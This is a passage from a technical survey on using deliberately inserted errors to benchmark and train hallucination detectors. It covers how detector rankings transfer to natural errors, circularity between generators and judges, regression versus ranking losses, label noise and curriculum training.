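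So the controlled data was useful for developing a detector but poor for choosing among existing ones. This may be because comparing facts is a sensible way to find many kinds of error, while FENICE responded to something specific to the rewritten conversations. BN and colleagues suggest that FENICE was sensitive to the large changes in the text.

#### Detectors that keep their order but lose accuracy

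A study of image captions had more encouraging results for rankings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, had Gemini 3 Pro write long descriptions of 1,000 images. Annotators corrected the mistakes, which produced a record of real errors and a set of clean captions. Gemini 3 Flash then inserted new errors into the clean captions. To make these errors difficult to detect, the researchers removed every one that GPT-5.2 found without seeing the image.

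More than a dozen models then had to mark the exact words that were wrong, this time with access to the image. The table gives F1 scores for some of them.

| Detector | Real errors | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The inserted errors were far easier to find than real ones, even though the researchers had filtered out the easy ones. Wang and colleagues explain that an inserted error is a local change to a clean text, while a real error is connected to how the model wrote the whole description. If a model misreads a chart, for example, the rest of its description may fit the misreading.

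Yet the detectors ranked similarly on both sets, with a Spearman correlation of 0.856 for F1. This fills some of the gap that Meta-Judge leaves, because it ranks detectors, but the task is different. The detectors also varied widely in ability, and some found almost nothing in either set, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The test therefore provides less assurance about choosing between two good detectors.

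A similar loss of accuracy occurs with text. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a question's embedding was closer to the correct answer than to a false one. This worked for 88% to 97% of pairs from HaluEval, in which a language model wrote the false answers, but only for 69% to 78% of pairs with false answers written by people. Guessing would give 50%. The questions also differed, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole drop.

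Surface cues probably explain some of these gaps. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used a simple measure of word similarity as a control in a test of 22 detectors. This control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval but only about 0.50 on two benchmarks of freely written answers. On one of these, RAGTruth, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Most of the detectors read a model's internal state, so the results are weak evidence about claim checking or LLM judges. HaluEval and three other benchmarks in the study also put the correct answer into the prompt next to the false one, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider the main source of inflated scores. A dataset of planted errors that did not put both answers in the same prompt might inflate scores less.

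Planted errors can also exaggerate the difference between metrics. Kulkarni and colleagues compared BERTScore, run against the source, with UniEval's consistency score. BERTScore's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.22 higher on HaluEval's planted dialogue errors (0.61 against 0.39), but at most 0.05 higher on three sets of ordinary dialogue responses.

#### Errors that people disagree about

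*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects errors that ten language models made when summarizing short passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the errors in its 660 summaries. GPT-4 Turbo was the best detector, but every detector did badly, with a balanced accuracy between 45% and 58%.

These numbers don't show how detectors do on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues chose difficult ones. They ran five detectors on a larger collection and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. When detectors disagree about a summary, some of them must be wrong, so this selection lowers their accuracy. But MiniCheck, which wasn't used in the selection, also scored only 50% to 55%. FaithBench also has no matching set of planted errors, so it can't show how much harder natural errors are than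 planted ones.

Its labels are more informative because they cover cases that planted data usually lacks. Besides marking clearly unwanted errors, the annotators could label an addition benign if it was absent from the passage but true or reasonable, or questionable if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination. In 21% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most serious problem was a benign addition. Meta-Judge's scales have no level for a true addition that the source doesn't mention.

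Even specialists found the borderline cases hard. Working alone, they sometimes agreed no better than chance. After discussion, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, maximum 1) reached 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or clearly wrong, but only 0.58 when the labels included questionable cases. Planted errors usually have a definite answer, so a detector that does well on them has had little exposure to borderline cases.

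Later detectors do better. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B reached a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on FaithBench with FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge examples of hallucinations annotated by people. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 60.8% with the same method. Automatic methods can therefore detect some natural errors, but this improvement relied on the human annotation that synthetic data is supposed to replace.

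A detector trained on synthetic errors can also find most real errors but raise many false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on errors that a language model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 authentic reviews containing 20 real errors. The detector found all 20, but its false positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, it flagged about 250 sound ones. The perfect detection rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 errors.

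### Circularity

A model that grades errors it wrote itself may favor its own wording and overlook them, or it may be unusually good at recognizing the kinds of change it tends to make. The score alone wouldn't reveal either bias.

Eigler and colleagues acknowledge that a generator and a metric may share an architecture or training data, but they argue that this is mainly a critical problem when the generator is the same model as an LLM judge, which is not the case in their study. This is a fair reply for the seven metrics they used, since none of them uses Llama or Qwen to grade. But it holds only because they left out LLM judges, so the high meta-correlations don't show that the method is reliable for testing a judge.

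The medical study is more exposed to this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both chose the facts to remove and listed the facts for the most successful detectors. If it splits a note into the same facts both times, it will easily find the removed ones. It also wrote some of the summaries in the second dataset. The small drop on that dataset is some evidence against a large bias, but a test with another model as the detector would be more convincing.

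Direct tests, such as Selvam and Ghosh's comparison of judges on their own and other models' answers, have found little bias so far. Wang and colleagues' filter, which removes the errors that GPT-5.2 could find from the text alone, allows a similar check. Filtering lowered GPT-5.2's own F1 score from 0.63 to 0.43, but it lowered a small Qwen model's score almost as much, from 0.57 to 0.39. So the filter removed mostly errors that were easy in general, and few that only GPT-5.2 could detect.

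*HalluPeer* also tested its detectors, which were trained on errors generated by Qwen3-32B, on errors generated by Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. F1 changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on average on one of its three tasks and generally by no more than 0.05 on the other two, so the detectors had evidently learned more than Qwen's style. However, all three generators used the same list of error types and the same procedure, so the detectors may still have learned patterns that those instructions produce in any model.

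Related generators can also share a bias when no LLM judge is involved. On the RoSE summaries, the large BLEURT ranked first on damage from both Llama models when their prompts included examples, but 15th with human ratings. On Qwen's damage it ranked 19th. Someone who used only the two Llama models would have taken their agreement as confirmation, but adding Qwen would have revealed the conflict. It therefore makes sense to compare rankings from different families of generators before trusting any of them. If the rankings disagree, a small set of human ratings is needed to tell which is right, and Eigler and colleagues accept that new tasks and languages may still need such a pilot.

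## Training detectors on synthetic damage

A detector can also be trained to predict the damage level, mainly to get one that is cheap to run. In Jing and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 took 6.8 seconds and cost about 4.5 cents to grade one text and give reasons. The small entailment model HHEM took 0.007 seconds per text when run in batches. Small models like this need labeled examples from the field they will be used in, and deliberately damaging texts provides these without human annotation.

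### From a damage level to a loss

The simplest method is to split the scale into two classes and train a classifier on them. On Meta-Judge's scale for answers, a developer can label levels 0 to 2 "consistent" and levels 3 to 5 "inconsistent". The classifier then gets no information about severity. The right place to split the scale depends on the use. A developer who also wants to catch vague answers would label level 2 "inconsistent" too.

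Regression keeps all the levels. The model gives each text a score *s*, and training reduces the squared distance between the score and a target. With six levels, the target can be 5 minus the damage level *l*, so that higher is better:

L = (s − (5 − l))²

Pairwise ranking uses only the order. It takes two versions of the same reference, where version *a* has less damage than version *b*, and computes

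L = −ln σ(s_a − s_b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is small when *a* scores well above *b* and large when the order is wrong. Six versions of one answer make 15 pairs, so 1,000 references yield 15,000 training pairs.

An example shows how the two losses differ. Suppose the model scores two damaged answers about the Sydney Opera House, giving 2.6 to the level 3 answer with the wrong year and 1.6 to the level 5 answer in which everything is wrong.

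| | Wrong year (level 3) | Everything wrong (level 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Regression target | 2 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.36 | 2.56 |
| Effect of regression on the score | Lowers it slightly | Lowers it a lot |
| Effect of ranking on the score | Raises it | Lowers it equally |

The average regression loss is 1.46. The ranking loss is −ln σ(1) = 0.31, and it would be 1.31 if the two scores were swapped. If both scores were two points higher, the ranking loss would still be 0.31, but the regression loss would rise to 9.86. A model trained only on ranking can therefore order the versions of each answer perfectly and still have no usable threshold for flagging bad ones.

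A ranking loss suits scales whose levels are not comparable between questions, such as Gharsallah and colleagues' counts of changed facts. A regression loss makes more sense when a level means roughly the same thing for every question, which Meta-Judge tries to achieve with written definitions. A developer can also add the two losses.

Preference training applies the ranking idea to a language model that writes text instead of a score. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method, the loss is

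L = −ln σ(β × (g_w − g_l)), with g = ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y)

Here *y* is a response, π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to it, and π_ref(y) is its probability before training. *g* measures how much more likely training has made a response, with *w* marking the preferred response and *l* the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The standard loss ignores severity, so a rejected response with one wrong date counts the same as an invented story.

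*Beyond Seeing* (2026) combines preference training with severity scores for models that describe images. Its rubric gives a minor error 1 point, a moderate one 2 and a major one 3. A major error involves the central object, count, action or relation in the image. The training is meant to make the model hallucinate less, not to produce a detector.

Training labels can also record what kind of error a text contains and where it is. A pipeline that makes a specific edit already has this information, so keeping it takes almost no extra work.

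### What noisy labels do

Generators often fail to insert the requested damage, and how this affects training depends on the loss. A binary label stays correct as long as the text is consistent or inconsistent as intended. If the model was asked to fabricate a whole answer but only changed a date, the label "inconsistent" is still correct.

With squared error, the best prediction for a group of texts that the model can't tell apart is their average label. Suppose that 10% of the clean texts have the level 3 label of 2 instead of the clean label of 5, because the generator returned them unchanged. The model then learns to give clean texts 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. Such random noise pulls the scores toward the middle. Large labeling mistakes do the most harm, since a mistake of five levels adds 25 times as much loss as a mistake of one level.

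Mistakes in the damage levels don't affect ranking if the order stays the same. A level 4 text with only enough damage for level 3 still belongs below a level 2 text. If a share *e* of otherwise similar pairs is reversed, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln((1 − e)/e). This gap is 2.2 when 10% of pairs are reversed and 0.85 when 30% are. The model still learns the right order if fewer than half the pairs are reversed, but it becomes less confident as *e* grows.

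An unchanged copy causes trouble in ranking when training pairs it with the level 0 paraphrase. Neither text is more accurate, so the model can lower the loss only by learning an irrelevant difference in wording. Failures concentrated in short answers don't average out under any of the losses. A pipeline that adds errors cumulatively produces fewer reversed pairs, so its output suits ranking well.

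### Metrics trained on severity

Researchers trained metrics to predict the severity of synthetic errors before large language models could write those errors. BLEURT (2020) learned first from artificially altered sentences, with targets from existing metrics and an entailment model, and then from human ratings. Xu and colleagues' SEScore (2022) used no human ratings and learned to predict the weighted total of minor and severe edits described earlier.

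SEScore outperformed every other metric trained without human labels and came close to the best ones trained with them. It was weak on punctuation errors and long texts, and its ranking was unreliable when human ratings differed by less than a point. *SESCORE2* (2022) kept this severity total but changed how the errors and labels are made. It damages a sentence using retrieved text, then derives the severity from the damaged sentence and the original's translation.

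These metrics show that a model can learn a useful quality score from graded damage alone. They don't establish whether the same approach works for factual consistency, because the human ratings they are meant to match cover overall quality, including grammar and fluency.

### Severity is different from difficulty

An error's severity depends on the text and its reader, while how hard it is to detect depends on the detector and the evidence it has. A wrong year does little damage to the Opera House answer, but a detector without the reference could easily miss it. Crediting the building to a Roman emperor is a much worse error and much easier to catch. But some severe errors are also hard to detect, such as the dangerous hundredfold dose error in Farrow and colleagues' test.

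*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grades 10,000 false medical answers by difficulty. Qwen2.5 14B wrote false answers to questions based on medical papers, keeping each within 10% of the correct answer's length. Three other models then received both answers, without the paper, and had to pick the more accurate one. A false answer was "hard" if all three picked it, "medium" if two did, and "easy" if only one did. The easy tier also contains answers that repeatedly failed the checks.

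The table gives F1 scores for detecting the false answers.

| Detector | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, with the relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

GPT-4o mini was one of the three models used to set the tiers, so its steep decline partly results from how they were set. GPT-4o had no part in setting them but declined too, so the tiers reflect more than the quirks of those three models. The last column shows how much difficulty depends on evidence. With the passage, the detectors did about as well on hard answers as they had on easy ones without it, although the amount of damage was the same.

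The answers that fooled the models were also slightly more similar to the correct answers, with an average embedding similarity of 0.715, compared with 0.696 for the others. This fits the idea that small changes are harder to detect, but the difference is too small to predict from its similarity whether an answer will fool a model.

Incomplete answers were the hardest type to detect. A Qwen model caught 54% of them, compared with 77% of answers with fabricated evidence, though the latter make up only 0.5% of the dataset, so that figure is based on few cases. The benchmark's example of an incomplete answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria" when the question is how penicillin treats strep throat. The answer is true, so a detector that accepts it has not missed a false statement.

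Hallucinations that are hard to detect tend to be close to the truth. If a developer used MedHallu's difficulty tiers as damage levels, the detector would learn to give some of the most nearly correct answers the worst scores.

Regression on severity also gives the most weight to heavily damaged texts, which are the easiest to detect. With squared error, scoring a complete fabrication as a perfect 5 adds 25 to the loss, while scoring a level 1 text as 5 adds only 1. Ranking has less of this problem because the loss has the same form for a pair with levels 0 and 1 as for a pair with levels 0 and 5.

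### From easy to hard examples

A *curriculum* is an order for the training examples, normally from easy to hard. The easy-to-hard order is meant to let a model learn the basic distinction from clear cases before it sees subtle ones.

Severity can replace difficulty as a way to order training examples when no difficulty ratings exist. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system for detecting false messages among AI agents running energy systems, uses only high-severity errors for the first four of its ten training epochs (passes through the data), then mixes all severities. Each example is still labeled simply as right or wrong, so severity affects only the order of training. The main part of the loss gives no weight to errors that the agents make by themselves from correct inputs, so the detector learns mostly from planted errors and the errors they cause.

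In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty directly, using MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, to estimate the probability that the context supports each false answer. The higher the probability, the harder the answer is to catch. They discarded answers below 0.25 as too easy and sorted the rest from easiest to hardest. The training set had 17,000 pairs from MedHallu and the general benchmark HaluEval, each with a correct answer as the preferred response and a false one as the rejected.

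They used DPO to train two small Llama 3.2 models, which they call HaluCheck (unrelated to Qiu and colleagues' benchmark). For comparison, they trained the same models on examples in random order. The table shows F1 on test questions from the same two benchmarks.

| Model | MedHallu, untrained | Random order | Curriculum | HaluEval, untrained | Random order | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
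| 1 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The curriculum did better than random order in all four comparisons. On HaluEval, though, training the larger model in random order left it worse than with no training, and the curriculum beat the untrained model by only about 0.03, so most of its apparent benefit there comes from avoiding the harm of random order.

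The smaller model's improvement on MedHallu came mostly from flagging nearly every answer as false. Its precision of 0.511 and F1 of 0.664 imply that it caught about 95% of false answers, but its accuracy was 52.7%, barely better than guessing. A detector that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 0.667. The larger model did learn something, since its accuracy on MedHallu rose from 56.6% to 78.2%.

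The method section leaves some doubt about what the models learned. The published algorithm always labels the correct answer as preferred over the false one, which would teach a model to give correct answers, but the test requires the model to judge somebody else's answer. The appendix gives both four and 25 as the number of epochs. Each epoch goes from easy to hard examples, so the model would see the hardest ones early in training and then return to the easy ones.

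On three other collections of questions, the larger model's average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 59.2%. Pandit and colleagues call these zero-shot tests, but one collection is PubMedQA, the source of MedHallu's questions, and its false answers are also deliberate alterations. The gain on MedHallu may also be partly due to style, because Farrow and colleagues found that more than 85% of its false answers make sense without the context, while many of the correct ones refer to it.

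### Tuning a small model on right and wrong examples

HHEM did well on Jing and colleagues' JSON property data only after they had converted it to plain text. They fine-tuned the model on 400 correct and 400 hallucinated property descriptions to see whether it could learn to handle raw JSON without getting worse on other texts. After five epochs, the model no longer tolerated creative wording, so they settled on three. They trained one version on contradictions and another on unsupported additions, then tested both on the five-sentence conversation summaries. The table shows the average score on a scale from 1 to 5.

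| Version of HHEM | Original summaries | Every sentence contradicts the source | Every sentence has an unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 4.25 | 1.55 | 3.27 |
| Tuned on contradictions | 3.83 | 1.10 | 1.96 |
| Tuned on additions | 4.16 | 1.15 | 1.08 |

Training on additions lowered the score for summaries full of additions from 3.27 to 1.08 and hardly affected the score for clean ones. It also made the model better at detecting contradictions. That is a large effect for 800 examples, and it carried over from property descriptions to conversations. (The improvement may be somewhat smaller, given the doubt about the untuned model's 3.27.)

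However, GPT-4o wrote the additions in both the training and the test data in the same way, by attaching outside knowledge to a correct sentence. The tuned model may have learned to recognize that construction, and the study did not test it on natural hallucinations. A score of 1.08 is also a poor measure of severity, because those summaries still contain all their original facts. Training on right-or-wrong labels rewards a model for scoring flawed texts at the bottom of the scale.

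### Making training errors resemble real ones

Zhang, Gangal and colleagues damaged the responses of the system they wanted to monitor instead of human-written references (*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, 2024). GPT-4 rewrote each response twice, once to make it faithful to the source and once to make it hallucinate. The prompt listed no error types. Each rewrite cost about 0.8 cents, compared with 20 cents for a human label.

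The researchers trained T5-base, a model with 223 million parameters, on rewritten responses from a simulated chatbot. They tested it on 312 GPT-4 responses that people had labeled, in which any errors occurred naturally. The detector reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the two classes) of 0.762. The same model scored 0.702 when trained on HaluEval's planted errors and 0.625 when trained on FADE, an older dataset whose errors are mostly swapped or added names. The best detector that needed no training scored 0.687.

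The test set contains only responses with high-confidence labels, which makes it easier than real use. On another dialogue dataset with three classes, the gain was much smaller, from 0.459 with the best earlier synthetic data to 0.473.

The advantage seems to come from more realistic errors. In 54% of GPT-4's own hallucinations, the response gave something an attribute that the source didn't mention. The same was true of 53% of the new synthetic errors, 44% of HaluEval's and only 16% of FADE's. But the resemblance is far from complete, because 31% of GPT-4's errors fitted none of the listed patterns, compared with 5% of the new synthetic ones.

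The "faithful" labels were very noisy. When people checked 100 responses and both rewrites of each, only 51% of the "faithful" rewrites were faithful, compared with 41% of the original responses. The "hallucinated" labels were much more reliable, as only 5% of those rewrites were faithful.

Training can still work because most labels are right for both faithful and unfaithful texts. With equal numbers of both kinds of rewrite, 51 of every 56 truly faithful texts are labeled "faithful", compared with 49 of every 144 unfaithful ones. The wrong labels are not random, because the rewriting left 48 of 59 natural hallucinations in texts labeled "faithful". As a result, the detector sometimes learned to accept the errors it was supposed to find. Replacing the faithful rewrites with the original responses lowered macro-F1 further, from 0.762 to 0.683.

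*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the generator more guidance. A developer describes the errors to expect and supplies an example of each. A language model summarizes the style of the correct responses, including their length and tone, and the generator has to match it. The generator writes three candidates per error pattern, and a judge keeps the one that is most hallucinated and most plausible.

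The experiments used three hallucination patterns (a nonsensical reply, a confused name and irrelevant content), three dialogue datasets and six generators. The trained detectors averaged an F1 of 0.938 on data from the generator they were trained on, while the generators averaged 0.613 when prompted to act as detectors. On data from other generators, the trained detectors' score dropped to 0.846. Training on a mix of several generators' output, without adding examples, raised this to 0.878 and made the results more consistent, but lowered the score on familiar generators to 0.912.

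Style matching helped less than the design suggests. A baseline without it scored 0.867 on unfamiliar generators, better than detectors trained with style matching on a single generator. Mixing generators therefore looks like the more useful precaution.

The detectors also depended on being trained on the right kind of error. When Xie and colleagues left confused names out of the training data for one collection, the F1 for detecting them fell from 0.858 to 0.451, though with mixed generators it fell only from 0.829 to 0.762. Leaving out nonsensical or irrelevant replies made little difference. A developer can't count on a detector learning to find confused names, the closest of the three to an ordinary factual error, from other kinds of damage. All the tests used synthetic errors.

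### Labels with evidence and corrections

MiniCheck (2024) established a popular way to train small fact-checkers. Language models write pairs of documents and claims, and the checker is trained to predict whether each document supports its claim. Among its successors, FactCG uses harder examples built from graphs of connected facts, and ClearCheck generates reasoning before its answer. Neither beat MiniCheck when *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared them on six benchmarks of text from language models. MiniCheck averaged a macro-F1 of 81.4%, FactCG 80.3% and ClearCheck 79.4%.

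All three learn to give a simple verdict. Bai and colleagues instead trained models to go through a text sentence by sentence, quote the evidence, name the type of error, explain it and correct it. To make the training examples, language models summarized a document and found the evidence for each sentence of the summary. They then applied nine kinds of edit, such as swapping names, reversing cause and effect, or turning a forecast into a fact. Each edit came with an explanation, and the original sentence served as the correction.

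This produced 15,660 training examples. When people checked 100 of them, only five had a problem with the error or its label, although another 17 had a flawed claim or incomplete evidence.

The most informative experiment compares three versions of Qwen3 8B, one of which was trained on the same texts with only right-or-wrong labels. FRANK is a human-annotated collection of real errors made by summarization systems.

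| Version of Qwen3 8B | Synthetic test set | FRANK | Average of the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 51.2% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Trained on right or wrong | 82.7% | 72.0% | 69.9% |
| Trained on the full labels | 92.3% | 80.8% | 83.7% |

Training on right-or-wrong labels greatly improved the model's performance on synthetic errors but not on natural ones, and it made the model worse on four of the six benchmarks. A developer who tested only on synthetic text would have concluded that the training worked. Training on the full labels improved performance on both kinds of error and brought the model's average to within about two points of GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025.

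It is less clear which part of the labels was responsible. Bai and colleagues credit the error types, but the right-or-wrong version also seems to have left out the evidence, explanations and corrections. In a related experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained to output only the error type identified it correctly in 20.6% of cases (averaged over the classes), compared with 90.9% for a model trained on the full format. The step-by-step comparison with the source therefore probably mattered more than the error types alone.

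Naming the error type did not transfer well either. The Qwen model's accuracy over the classes fell from 92.3% on synthetic errors to 38.7% on FRANK. Some of that drop comes from summaries with several errors, for which the model usually names only one. Even so, the model was much better at detecting errors than at identifying their type.

With the detailed output, the detector also loses much of the speed that makes small detectors attractive. Each check takes 34 to 38 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for Zhang and colleagues' detector.

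### Do graded labels produce better detectors?

Few of these projects train on graded damage at all. The table separates the training labels from the text used for testing.

| Study | What the model learns to predict | Tested on models' natural errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (SEScore) | Severity total | Yes, but against ratings of general quality |
| Aristombayeva and colleagues, severity classifiers | Mild, moderate or severe | No |
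| Aristombayeva and colleagues, detectors | Altered or not | No, but on false stories by people |
| Jing and colleagues | Right or wrong | No |
| Pandit and colleagues (*Teaching with Lies*) | Right or wrong, ordered by difficulty | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Right or wrong | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Right or wrong, plus "generic" on one dataset | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues | Error type, evidence, explanation and correction | Yes |

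None of them uses natural hallucinations to compare detectors trained on graded labels with detectors trained on right-or-wrong labels. Bai and colleagues come closest, but their labels give the type of error, not its severity. Xu and colleagues planned to release versions of SEScore with and without severity. These could be compared, but only as measures of general quality.

Aristombayeva and colleagues trained right-or-wrong detectors and severity classifiers on the same fabricated news. The detectors did at least as well on real false stories as on synthetic ones. The best Kazakh detector had a macro-F1 of 0.88 on the real ones and 0.86 on the synthetic ones. The researchers could not run the same test on the severity classifiers because fact-checkers had marked the real stories only as false.

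Missing labels are therefore a large part of the problem. A fair comparison would train one base model three times on the same damaged texts, once each with a binary classification loss, a regression loss and a ranking loss, and then test each version on natural errors that people had graded by severity. FaithBench, which labels additions as benign, questionable or unwanted, is a possible starting point, but its labels grade how acceptable an error is more than how much of the text is wrong.
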